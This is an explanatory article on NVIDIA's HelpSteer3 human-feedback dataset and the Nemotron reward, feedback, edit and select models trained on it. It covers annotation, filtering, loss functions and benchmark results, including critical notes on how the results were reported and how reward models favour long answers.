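# NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models trained on HelpSteer3

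## Reward models before 2025 and the making of HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA published in 2025, is a large collection of human feedback on chatbot answers. It contains written comments on answers, improved versions of some of those answers, and judgments of which of two answers is better. NVIDIA trained several language models on it and released them under its Nemotron brand. Some are reward models, which rate answers to guide training or to help choose among several answers. Others criticise and rewrite answers while a system is in use.

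Reward models are useful because much of what people ask chatbots to do is hard for a program to check. A program can check a sum or run code against tests. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter and no program can easily verify them. People can judge these qualities, but training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people could supply one at a time.

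Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt (the user's request and any earlier conversation), and developers train a reward model to reproduce their choices. Second, developers use the reward model in place of people to train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. The policy gets better at producing whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the policy will tend to write long answers.

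### The Bradley-Terry formula

The simplest kind is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number without writing anything first. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the end of the answer into a single number, the reward r. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, set out the traditional way of training such a model, which rests on the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. For answers A and B to the same prompt,

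P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model in effect predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer A. The Bradley-Terry loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is about 0.20 and training changes little. The loss is about 1.70 if the person chose B, which the model gave only an 18% chance, and training then makes a larger change, raising r_B and lowering r_A.

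The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. Training therefore doesn't put the scores of answers to different prompts, such as one about cooking and one about tax law, on a common scale. NVIDIA warned users of its 2024 reward model that scores can be compared between answers to the same prompt but not across prompts.

### NVIDIA's starting point in 2024

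That model grew out of an earlier dataset. In June 2024, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released 10,681 prompts with two answers each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the first reward models learned to predict those ratings directly. In October, Wang and colleagues added judgments of which answer in each pair was better, to compare the two training methods on the same material. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the best model trained on ratings reached 93.0% and the best trained on preferences alone reached 92.7%. Training on ratings first and preferences second produced Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 94.1% and on 1 October 2024 ranked first among more than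 140 reward models. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* described the score as picking the answer that people prefer 94% of the time. This slightly overstates the result, because the figure is an average over four categories of test pairs, and the model scored 85.7% on hard chat questions. By May 2025 the top models on RewardBench had passed 95%.

Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because its annotators were fluent in English and had no expertise in programming. NVIDIA built HelpSteer3 largely to fill these two gaps.

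### Prompts and answers

The prompts come from two public collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that users chose to share, up to April 2023, and WildChat has about a million, up to April 2024. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took code and non-English prompts that HelpSteer2 had left unused in ShareGPT. It took general and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) prompts from WildChat to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2.

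For code and foreign languages, NVIDIA drew prompts roughly in proportion to how common each language was in ShareGPT. It sorted the WildChat prompts into about 4,400 topics, sampled evenly across them, and took extra prompts from the two highest of five complexity levels. This sampling gives rare and difficult requests more weight than they have in ordinary use.

Seventeen models wrote the answers, with two different models answering each prompt. They ranged from Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters to NVIDIA's own Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. All were popular in August 2024, when the annotation began, and had terms that allowed commercial reuse. NVIDIA left out ChatGPT because providers of proprietary models commonly forbid using their output to develop competing models, and it wanted data that companies could use freely. In conversations with several turns, the team also replaced ChatGPT's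 earlier replies with new ones from its own pool of models. A user's second message may therefore respond to something that the new first reply does not contain. Wang and colleagues inspected around a hundred such conversations by hand before annotation and judged the problem rare.

Automated filters and manual checks removed harmful or illegal content, profanity, stereotypes and personal information. Annotators flagged any that remained, and they also skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The ban on unsafe content applied regardless of intent, so it covered even a novelist asking how a hero might build a makeshift bomb. A reward model trained on these data therefore gets few direct examples of how a chatbot should handle a dangerous request.

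### The annotators and what they produced

NVIDIA recruited annotators through Scale AI for the General, STEM and Code subsets and through Translated for the Multilingual subset. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, Code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and Multilingual annotators needed fluency in the relevant language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated preferences. People in the United States made up 57% of the General annotators but only 25% of the Code annotators, of whom another 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt.

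Annotators could search the internet to check facts but could not use large language models (LLMs), and both companies took measures to prevent it. Some earlier datasets had instead used GPT-4 as the judge. Wang and colleagues object that such data can be only about as good as the judgment of GPT-4, which scored 86.0% on RewardBench, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

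HelpSteer3 includes three kinds of human annotation on the same pool of prompts and answers: comments, edits and preferences. In HelpSteer3-Feedback, annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful a single answer was. Separate annotators then edited some of the answers to follow those comments. After further processing, these comments and edits were used to train the models that criticise and rewrite answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 3 to 5 annotators independently compared the two answers to each prompt and justified their preference in one or two sentences.

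The comparison used a scale with six steps:

| Judgment | Response 1 better | Response 2 better |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | −1 | 1 |
| Better | −2 | 2 |
| Much better | −3 | 3 |

The preference scale has no zero, which would mean a tie. NVIDIA had already removed that option in HelpSteer2 to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. They could opt out only by marking both answers as too poor to compare.

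The guidelines rank the criteria. Overall helpfulness comes first and should drive the strength of the preference. Correctness and completeness come next, with particular attention to whether the answer follows the instructions and gets its facts right, followed by coherence and clarity, including good formatting. Length and complexity of language come last and should normally matter only when everything else is tied. Annotators had to weigh errors by their effect rather than count them. In one example from the guidelines, about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England but gets the date and city right.

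The code and multilingual subsets had extra rules. Code annotators also considered whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Multilingual annotators penalised answers in the wrong language, more heavily if the user was unlikely to understand that language. For a Chinese prompt, a reply in English lost 2 points for coherence and a reply in Japanese lost 4.

### Filtering the judgments

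People disagree about such comparisons, sometimes because someone has missed something. NVIDIA handled these disagreements in three steps. Suppose five annotators rate a pair −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2.

1. Keep the three judgments that agree most. Here these are 1, 2 and 2.
2. Drop the whole sample if those three differ by more than 2. Here they differ by 1, so the sample stays.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number. The average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the sample enters the dataset as "Response 2 is better".

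In the HelpSteer2 work, Wang and colleagues give the example of a sample with the judgments −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points, so the sample is discarded. For HelpSteer3, the team also discarded any sample that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer.

Judgments of −1, −1 and 1 span only 2 points, so they were kept, but their average rounds to 0. NVIDIA published such samples but left them out of reward model training. Because the scale has no zero, two judgments favoring different responses can lie within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and the average of any three judgments that mix these values rounds to 0. So in every pair that NVIDIA used to train a scalar reward model on these data, the three retained annotators had all picked the same winner.

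NVIDIA measures agreement between annotators with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. HelpSteer3-Preference scores 0.89, which is high, but Wang and colleagues give this figure for data from which they had already removed outliers and the most disputed samples. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the result. In the older HelpSteer2 preferences, for which they published a figure at each stage, kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.843 after they removed outliers and widely disputed samples, and to 0.878 after they also removed samples with a preference of zero. The raw HelpSteer3 judgments may have been more consistent than the raw HelpSteer2 ones, given the specialist annotators,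 but there is no published figure. The 0.89 therefore shows how consistent the filtered data is, and is a poor guide to how often two people would agree on a new pair of answers.

### Size, limits and licence

After filtering, 40,476 preference samples remained, more than four times as many as in the HelpSteer2 preference data.

| Subset | Samples | Share | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | WildChat |
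| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | ShareGPT |

The Code subset covers 14 programming languages, with Python at 38% and the web languages JavaScript, HTML and CSS together at 23%. The Multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages. Chinese accounts for 30% of it, and Korean, French and Spanish for about 10% each.

In General, STEM and Code, judgments cluster around −2 and 2, so annotators usually saw a clear winner, but in Multilingual they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from the older ShareGPT collection, so the two answers differed less. The Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their judgments cluster around −2 and 2, which is some evidence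 that the collection's age is not the whole explanation. Because only one company worked on each subset, it is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA acknowledge several limits of HelpSteer3. No samples combine the specialist areas, so there are no code prompts written in Korean, for example. Many programming and natural languages are missing. The prompts date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers note that users have since brought harder requests to more capable systems. They also left out very long conversations, prompts that called for answers of more than 2,000 words, and questions that required knowledge of events after July 2024.

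NVIDIA released HelpSteer3 under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt the data, including commercially, if they credit the source. The French company Mistral developed two of the seventeen models, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, and NVIDIA needed a separate contract with it to publish their answers under this licence.

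## March 2025: models that criticise and rewrite answers

On 18 March 2025 NVIDIA released three models trained on HelpSteer3. A Feedback model writes comments on a draft answer, an Edit model rewrites the draft to follow them, and a Select model, which is a scalar reward model, picks the best of several results. Wang and colleagues described the approach that month and published it in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July.

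The system is a form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation while answering to get a better answer. The best-known examples at the time were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The usual ways of training such models need tasks whose answers a program can check. Wang and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for speeches, research ideas and plans for complex software. They point to OpenAI's finding that people preferred GPT-4o, which does not reason first, to o1 for personal writing.

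The method copies the way people ask colleagues to comment on a draft. A comment can carry more information than a score, since a low correctness score on a long answer doesn't show where the mistake is. Earlier research had found that language models can correct code, reasoning and summaries when they receive good criticism. Wang and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this on general requests, and there was some evidence that models without special training criticise poorly.

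### From draft to edited answer

In its basic form, the system has four steps.

1. A chatbot writes a draft.
2. The Feedback model writes 10 comments on it, with some randomness so that they differ. Each begins with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", and then gives reasons.
3. The system discards comments that call the draft perfectly helpful, because they suggest no changes, and picks up to three of the rest at random.
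4. The Edit model receives the prompt, the draft and the chosen comments, and writes a new version.

In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a user asks how far the Earth is from the Sun and the draft answer is "93 million miles". The sample comment in NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Feedback* (2025) describes this as partially helpful and suggests adding astronomical units and the effect of the elliptical orbit. The edited answer in NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Edit* (2025) includes both, along with the distance in kilometres and its range of about 91.5 to 94.5 million miles. It is five sentences long, so someone who wanted a quick fact might prefer the draft.

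### Training the Feedback and Edit models

Both models started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The Feedback model learned by imitating the human comments on 81,642 answers, about 5% of which the team held back for validation. Keeping up to three comments per answer helped the model learn to vary its criticism.

The Edit model first learned by imitating human edits of 14,461 answers. The team had not recorded which comments each editor had acted on, so it used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare every comment with the editor's summary of changes and removed comments that the summary did not address. It also included the remaining comments in every possible order to teach the model that their order doesn't matter.

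After this stage, the Edit model still returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments named clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect the training objective caused this. Imitation training scores a model on each token (a word or part of a word), and human editors keep most of the original text, so a model that copies the draft gets most tokens right.

The team fixed this with a small reward model for edits. The data for it existed partly because NVIDIA had not made clear to its annotation company that editors should follow the comments, and some had made whatever changes they thought best. The company later redid some of this work, which left 3,274 answers with both a "bad" edit that strayed from the comments and a "good" one that followed them. In one example, a comment on an answer about destination weddings called a point about "unique experiences" unnecessary. The good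 edit removed that point, while the bad edit also removed a paragraph on the local economy and added advice about legal paperwork.

Half of the reward model's training pairs compared a good edit with a bad one, and the other half compared a good edit with an unchanged copy of the draft. The model used the same Bradley-Terry loss as ordinary reward models. The team then trained the Edit model by reinforcement learning. For each draft and its comments, the Edit model wrote four versions, and the algorithm made a version more likely if its reward exceeded the average of the other three. After this training, the Edit model no longer returned exact copies of drafts.

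This reward measures how faithfully an edit follows the comments, rather than how good the answer is. NVIDIA acknowledges that a bad edit could still improve the draft. A faithful edit can also carry over a mistake in a comment. The data for this stage covered only General and STEM prompts. Training both models and the edit reward model took the equivalent of only about 149 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

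### Results on Arena Hard

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on Arena Hard, a test that Li, Chiang and colleagues describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They built its 500 prompts from difficult questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. More than half the prompts are about code. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model twice, swapping their order. A score of 85.0 means an estimated 85% win rate against the older model. Li and colleagues found a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings, but the scores still reflect an AI judge's preferences. A later version has new prompts and different judges, so its scores are not comparable with those below.

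| Model that wrote the draft | Draft alone (95% interval) | With Feedback and Edit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.4 (59.9–64.9) | 74.8 (73.1–77.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 47.5 (45.0–50.2) | 76.2 (73.9–78.5) |

The gain is large for the two weaker drafters and small for the strongest, where the intervals overlap. Google's Gemma started 15 points below Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but ended at about the same level, which suggests that much of the quality of its final answers came from the 70B models that criticised and rewrote its drafts. The draft still matters, since the best final answers started from the strongest model's drafts.

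For the Nemotron drafter, scores also rose on two other tests with GPT-4 judges, from 8.98 to 9.16 out of 10 on MT Bench and from 57.6 to 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Editing made its MT Bench answers about 19% longer. AlpacaEval corrects for length, so longer answers alone probably do not explain the gain there.

Model size also mattered. The Nemotron drafter's Arena Hard score fell from 85.0 to 83.9 when the team used 8-billion-parameter Feedback and Edit models trained without reinforcement learning.

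### Which parts of the system help

To find out what each part contributes, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system while keeping Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct as the drafter.

| Set-up | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 |
| Feedback and Edit models | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 |
| Same, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 |
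| Feedback model, drafter edits its own answer | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 |
| Drafter criticises and edits its own answer | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 |
| Edit model trained without comments | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 |

The full system scores highest on Arena Hard, and Wang and colleagues conclude that specially trained models and explicit comments are useful for hard prompts. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Every interval in the table overlaps with that of the full system, and the gap between 87.0 and 86.4 could easily be noise. All the set-ups answered the same 500 prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could have detected smaller differences, but the team published only a separate interval for each set-up.

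The Edit model trained without comments also had no reinforcement learning, so its fairest comparison is with 86.4, a gap of 1.9 points.

The order was different on AlpacaEval, where editing without comments scored highest and the full system scored lowest of the edited versions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to AlpacaEval's simple questions, such as how US states got their names, where a model can improve an answer without being told what is wrong. This is plausible, but the tests also differ in subject, since Arena Hard has far more code.

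Without special training, the drafter wrote comments with four or five times as many characters as the Feedback model's, often asking for more detail. Its final answers grew from about 2,200 to 3,600 characters on MT Bench. When it edited from the Feedback model's comments, it sometimes added phrases that a user would not want, such as "Here's the edited response:". Simply telling it to think step by step lowered its Arena Hard score to 81.2.

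### More drafts and more comments

The simplest way to use more computation is best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. NVIDIA raised the Nemotron drafter's Arena Hard score to 88.5 by choosing among 16 drafts with its 2024 reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Using the Feedback and Edit models to revise each draft before the reward model chose raised the score to 90.2. Choosing the best of 16 edits of a single draft, all made from the same comments, gave 89.6.

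More comments also helped. Many comments only praised or described the draft, and the team estimated that only about two in each batch of 10 were effective, meaning they pointed to something the Edit model could improve. The team therefore generated up to 64 comments per draft and ranked them by how often they contained "However", "improve", "lack", "benefit" or "but". It estimated that 16 of the 64 comments were effective, and this approach raised the score for a single draft from 87.0 to 89.0.

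The keyword rule is crude because it finds comments that sound critical without checking whether they are correct. In the Earth–Sun example that NVIDIA supplies with the Edit model, the top three of 16 comments include the incorrect criticism that "93 million miles" lacks a proper unit and needs an "m" at the end. That comment contains the keywords "However", "lack" and "but".

Combining 8 drafts with 16 effective comments each scored 91.0, with an interval of 90.0 to 92.2. Wang and colleagues estimated that this uses about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer, similar to best of 16 drafts, which scored 88.5. Their estimate fits the 8 drafts and 8 edits but seems to leave out the comments. The system writes 64 comments per draft, or 512 in total. If these are as long as the human comments, which average 438 characters, they add about 224,000 characters, as much text as 100 answers of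 the drafter's average length on MT Bench. The comparison with best of 16 therefore probably favours the system. The team did not test best-of-N with more than 16 drafts.

The user's wait grows much less than the amount of computation, because a system can write all the drafts at once, then all the comments, then all the edits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice as long as a single answer. A reasoning model such as R1, by contrast, has to write its long reasoning one token at a time.

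### The Select model

When the team read some of the results, they noticed that the 2024 reward model did not always choose the best answer. After the main experiments, the team tried a newer model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Select, and the score rose from 91.0 to 92.7.

According to *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Select* (2025), NVIDIA built the model on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained it with a "scaled" Bradley-Terry loss, which gives more weight to strong preferences than to slight ones. The 38,459 training pairs and 2,017 test pairs make up all of HelpSteer3-Preference, so Select learned from all four subsets, including Multilingual. In the sample output, the correct answer, "93 million miles", gets −4.78 and the wrong answer, "39 million miles", gets −7.22. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 92% chance that a person would prefer the correct answer. The model card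 gives no results on RewardBench or similar tests, so the main evidence that Select chooses better is the rise of 1.7 points, and the intervals before and after the change overlap.

The system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. Its lead over R1 is too small to mean much, since the system's interval runs from 91.5 to 93.6 and R1's score was given without an interval. NVIDIA had also used Arena Hard results to decide which parts of the system to scale up, which may have slightly raised its final score. Even so, models from the Llama 3 family had roughly matched R1 on this test without training on long reasoning.

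### A check with people

Wang and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the AI judge by having annotators compare the scaled-up system with the Nemotron drafter alone on 50 new General prompts. Three of eight in-house annotators judged each pair of answers, shown in random order. The team dropped six prompts where at least one annotator found both answers invalid.

| Average judgment of the system's answer | Prompts |
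|---|---|
| Much better | 1 |
| Better | 2 |
| Slightly better | 13 |
| About the same | 21 |
| Slightly worse | 6 |
| Worse | 1 |

The system did better on 16 of the 44 remaining prompts and worse on 7. Annotators mostly cited more accurate facts, better coherence and less padding. The result favours the system, but the sample is small. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven among the 23 prompts with a difference would occur about 9% of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.09). Nearly half the pairs were about equal, and most differences were slight. The check also included no Code prompts, although code makes up most of Arena Hard.

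### Training other models on the edited answers

Running the whole system for every question takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of another model or system. They used the scaled-up system to answer 22,644 prompts from HelpSteer3 and trained three models on the answers. Each model then answered the test questions directly, without comments or edits.

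| Model | Arena Hard before | Arena Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 | 88.4 |

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gained 26.4 points and, with a single answer, matched the Nemotron drafter's best-of-16 score. Some of this gain may come from the drafts rather than the comments and edits, because the Nemotron model that wrote them already scored 85.0. The team did not train a model on the unedited drafts for comparison. The Nemotron model's gain of 3.4 points is better evidence for the system, because the student and the drafter were the same model. Its intervals before and after training do not overlap. Answers also became longer, and those of the 8B model grew from about 1,300 to 3,400 characters on MT Bench.

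According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA soon used the Feedback, Edit and Select models to answer 20,000 prompts for the training data of its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. These answers were a tiny part of about 33 million samples, so their effect on the finished models is hard to judge.

One of those models, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, wrote the drafts for the highest score that NVIDIA published for the system, 93.4 on Arena Hard. It scored 88.3 on its own. NVIDIA's catalogue page for HelpSteer3 lists the 93.4 as first place on 18 March 2025. The sentence that gives the figure refers only to the tuning of Llama 3.3 70B models, but the page's table shows that the 49B model wrote the drafts. The interval for 93.4 runs from 92.3 to 94.4, so it is not clearly better than the 92.7 with the older drafter, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. In a blog post, NVIDIA (2025) credits the 92.7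 to the 49B model, but the research paper and all three model cards attribute it to the older one.

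## May and June 2025: the 70B scalar reward models

NVIDIA trained its Select model on all four subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference at once. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that splitting the data produced more accurate reward models. They trained the English model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, on the General, STEM and Code subsets, and the Multilingual model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual, on the Multilingual subset only.

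Both scalar reward models are built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. NVIDIA released the English model on 27 June and lists 30,799 pairs for training it and 1,614 for testing (NVIDIA, 2025). The Multilingual subset is about a quarter of that size. Training the English model took the equivalent of 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and training the Multilingual model took 6 hours. NVIDIA trained each model on its data only once, because reward models of this kind tend to overfit on a second pass.

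### The scaled Bradley-Terry loss

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats a pair the same way whether annotators found one answer slightly better or much better. In their HelpSteer2 work, Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled version that multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m × log(sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)),

where m runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Take the earlier example of two answers with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. If annotators slightly preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.20, and if they found it much better, the loss is 0.60. If they preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.70 for a slight preference and 5.10 for a strong one. Mistakes about clear cases therefore change the model most, much as if it had seen those pairs three times.

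An older method instead subtracts m, the strength of the preference, from the gap between the rewards. In the example, a "much better" pair would have an adjusted gap of 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 and a loss of 1.70, even though the model ranked the answers correctly. Models trained on the HelpSteer2 data scored 92.7% on RewardBench with the scaled loss and 91.5% with either the ordinary loss or the subtraction method. Wang and colleagues also expect annotation errors to affect the scaled loss less, since people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and those pairs get the least weight.

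Neither the ordinary loss nor the scaled one puts scores for different prompts on a common scale. In NVIDIA's example, the English model gives "1+1=2" a reward of 2.27 and "1+1=3" a reward of −5.81. The gap of about 8 is a very confident prediction, but 2.27 has no meaning alone. The 2024 predecessor's rewards for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer at −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

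A developer therefore can't clean a dataset by throwing out every answer below a fixed score. Ranking several answers to one prompt still works.

### What the three benchmarks measure

RewardBench, which NVIDIA had used in 2024, has 2,985 tasks in four categories. Chat compares good answers with bad ones, and Chat-Hard compares great answers with good ones. Safety pairs a refusal with a reply that complies with an unsafe request. Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers to math and coding problems.

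Wang and colleagues dropped RewardBench for the 2025 models. Top scores were above 95%, which left little room to tell good reward models apart. The benchmark also has artifacts, or accidental clues to the right choice. For example, some of its chat pairs contain answers from different chatbots, so a reward model can sometimes pick the winner by recognizing a chatbot's style.

Another problem is that GPT-4, rather than people, chose the winning response in part of Chat-Hard. In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4 judgments. Their model trailed by at most 2.2 points on the human-labeled subsets, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the GPT-4-labeled ones.

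RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, math, code and safety. Each comes with a correct and a wrong answer in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, and the benchmark's developers made wrong versions by inserting errors, sometimes by changing a single word. People then checked both versions. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt:

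- In easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting.
- In normal pairs, the two answers have the same style.
- In hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting.

A reward model that gives credit for length or formatting will do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that, of nearly 40 reward models tested, even the leading ones struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer. The overall score is an average over the four subject areas.

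JudgeBench has 350 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, covering general knowledge, logical reasoning, math and coding. The best reward model in the original JudgeBench study scored only 64.3%.

### Scores and the claimed gain of 10 points

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on different datasets and compared the results with existing reward models.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
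|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained on:** | | |
| General, STEM and Code (English model) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual (Multilingual model) | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All four HelpSteer3 subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| **Existing models:** | | |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7% | 66.9% |
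| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 62.3% |

Wang and colleagues claim a gain of about 10 points over the best previously reported results. The differences are 12.3 points on RM-Bench (82.4 against 70.1) and 9.4 on JudgeBench (73.7 against 64.3). But the earlier top models had 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new data from that of a larger and newer base model.

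The HelpSteer2-Preference row is a fairer comparison because only the data changed. Compared with it, the English model gained 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 5.1 on JudgeBench, while the Multilingual model gained 5.1 and 0.8. Taking the best HelpSteer3 model on each benchmark gives a gain of 5.1 points on both, which slightly overstates the benefit of the new data because no single model made both gains.

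Training on all four subsets together gained only 1.2 and 0.3 points, although HelpSteer3-Preference is several times as large. This result is also the best available guide to the accuracy of the Select model, which NVIDIA had trained in much the same way.

The JudgeBench figures are also imprecise. A score of 73.7% means 258 correct choices out of 350, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. The English model got 18 more pairs right than the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. Because both models judged the same pairs, comparing their results pair by pair would test this difference more precisely than comparing two separate margins of error, but the published results include only totals. The subject scores are even less precise. The coding scores are consistent with a total of 42 pairs, which would make the English model's lead over the Multilingual model (66.7% against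 59.5%) three pairs.

Wang and colleagues do not say which data they used to choose the finished models. For each dataset, they tried three learning rates, saved checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) and evaluated each one. In the 2024 work, whose recipe they followed, they shortlisted checkpoints mostly by loss on held-out HelpSteer2 data and then reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. If they used RM-Bench and JudgeBench the same way in 2025, the scores on those benchmarks would be somewhat too high. The comparison with HelpSteer2-Preference would be less affected, because the same procedure would have raised both scores.

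Both benchmarks are in English, so they don't measure how well the Multilingual model judges answers in other languages. Its scores do show that a model can learn to judge English answers from preferences about answers in Chinese, Korean or French.

### Length and formatting

The two models differ mostly in how much style affects their accuracy. The English model drops from 92.1% on easy pairs to 71.1% on hard ones, while the Multilingual model drops only from 86.5% to 80.0%. On normal pairs, where style gives no clue, they are almost equal at 85.7% and 85.4%.

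The training data probably explain this. In all four subsets, the answers annotators preferred were longer on average, but the difference in length was smallest in Multilingual. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each subset, so the difference in the data can be compared with the effect on the model.

| Training subset | Extra length of preferred answers | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
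|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The pattern is fairly consistent, although General and STEM are in the wrong order on hard pairs. However, it is based on only four subsets, which also differ in subject, language and annotators. The Multilingual subset's small size probably does not explain its result, since the model trained on the similarly small HelpSteer2-Preference scored 91.0% on easy pairs and 64.5% on hard ones.

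A reward model can learn to credit length itself even if the annotators did nothing wrong. Their guidelines told them to prefer the shorter answer in a tie, but a longer answer is often more complete. Training does not penalize the model for crediting length as long as length and quality go together, whereas RM-Bench separates the two.

More detailed results suggest that the English model's problem is worse than its hard score implies. When both answers were short, it chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when only the wrong answer was long, and to 54.9% when the wrong answer was also formatted. The corresponding figures for the Multilingual model were 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7%. When both answers were long and only the wrong one was formatted, the English model scored 75.8% and the Multilingual model 79.8%. Across the three kinds of hard pair, where the wrong answer was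 longer or more formatted, the English model averaged 63.5%, well below its published hard score of 71.1%, and the Multilingual model averaged 78.3%. The two sets of figures probably weight the subject areas differently.

The explanation fits formatting less well than length. Preferred answers in the Multilingual subset had 263% more headings than rejected ones, the largest gap of any subset, yet formatting affected the Multilingual model less than the English one. Headings were rare in all the subsets, averaging 0.33 per preferred Multilingual answer, so the model may have had few chances to learn from them.

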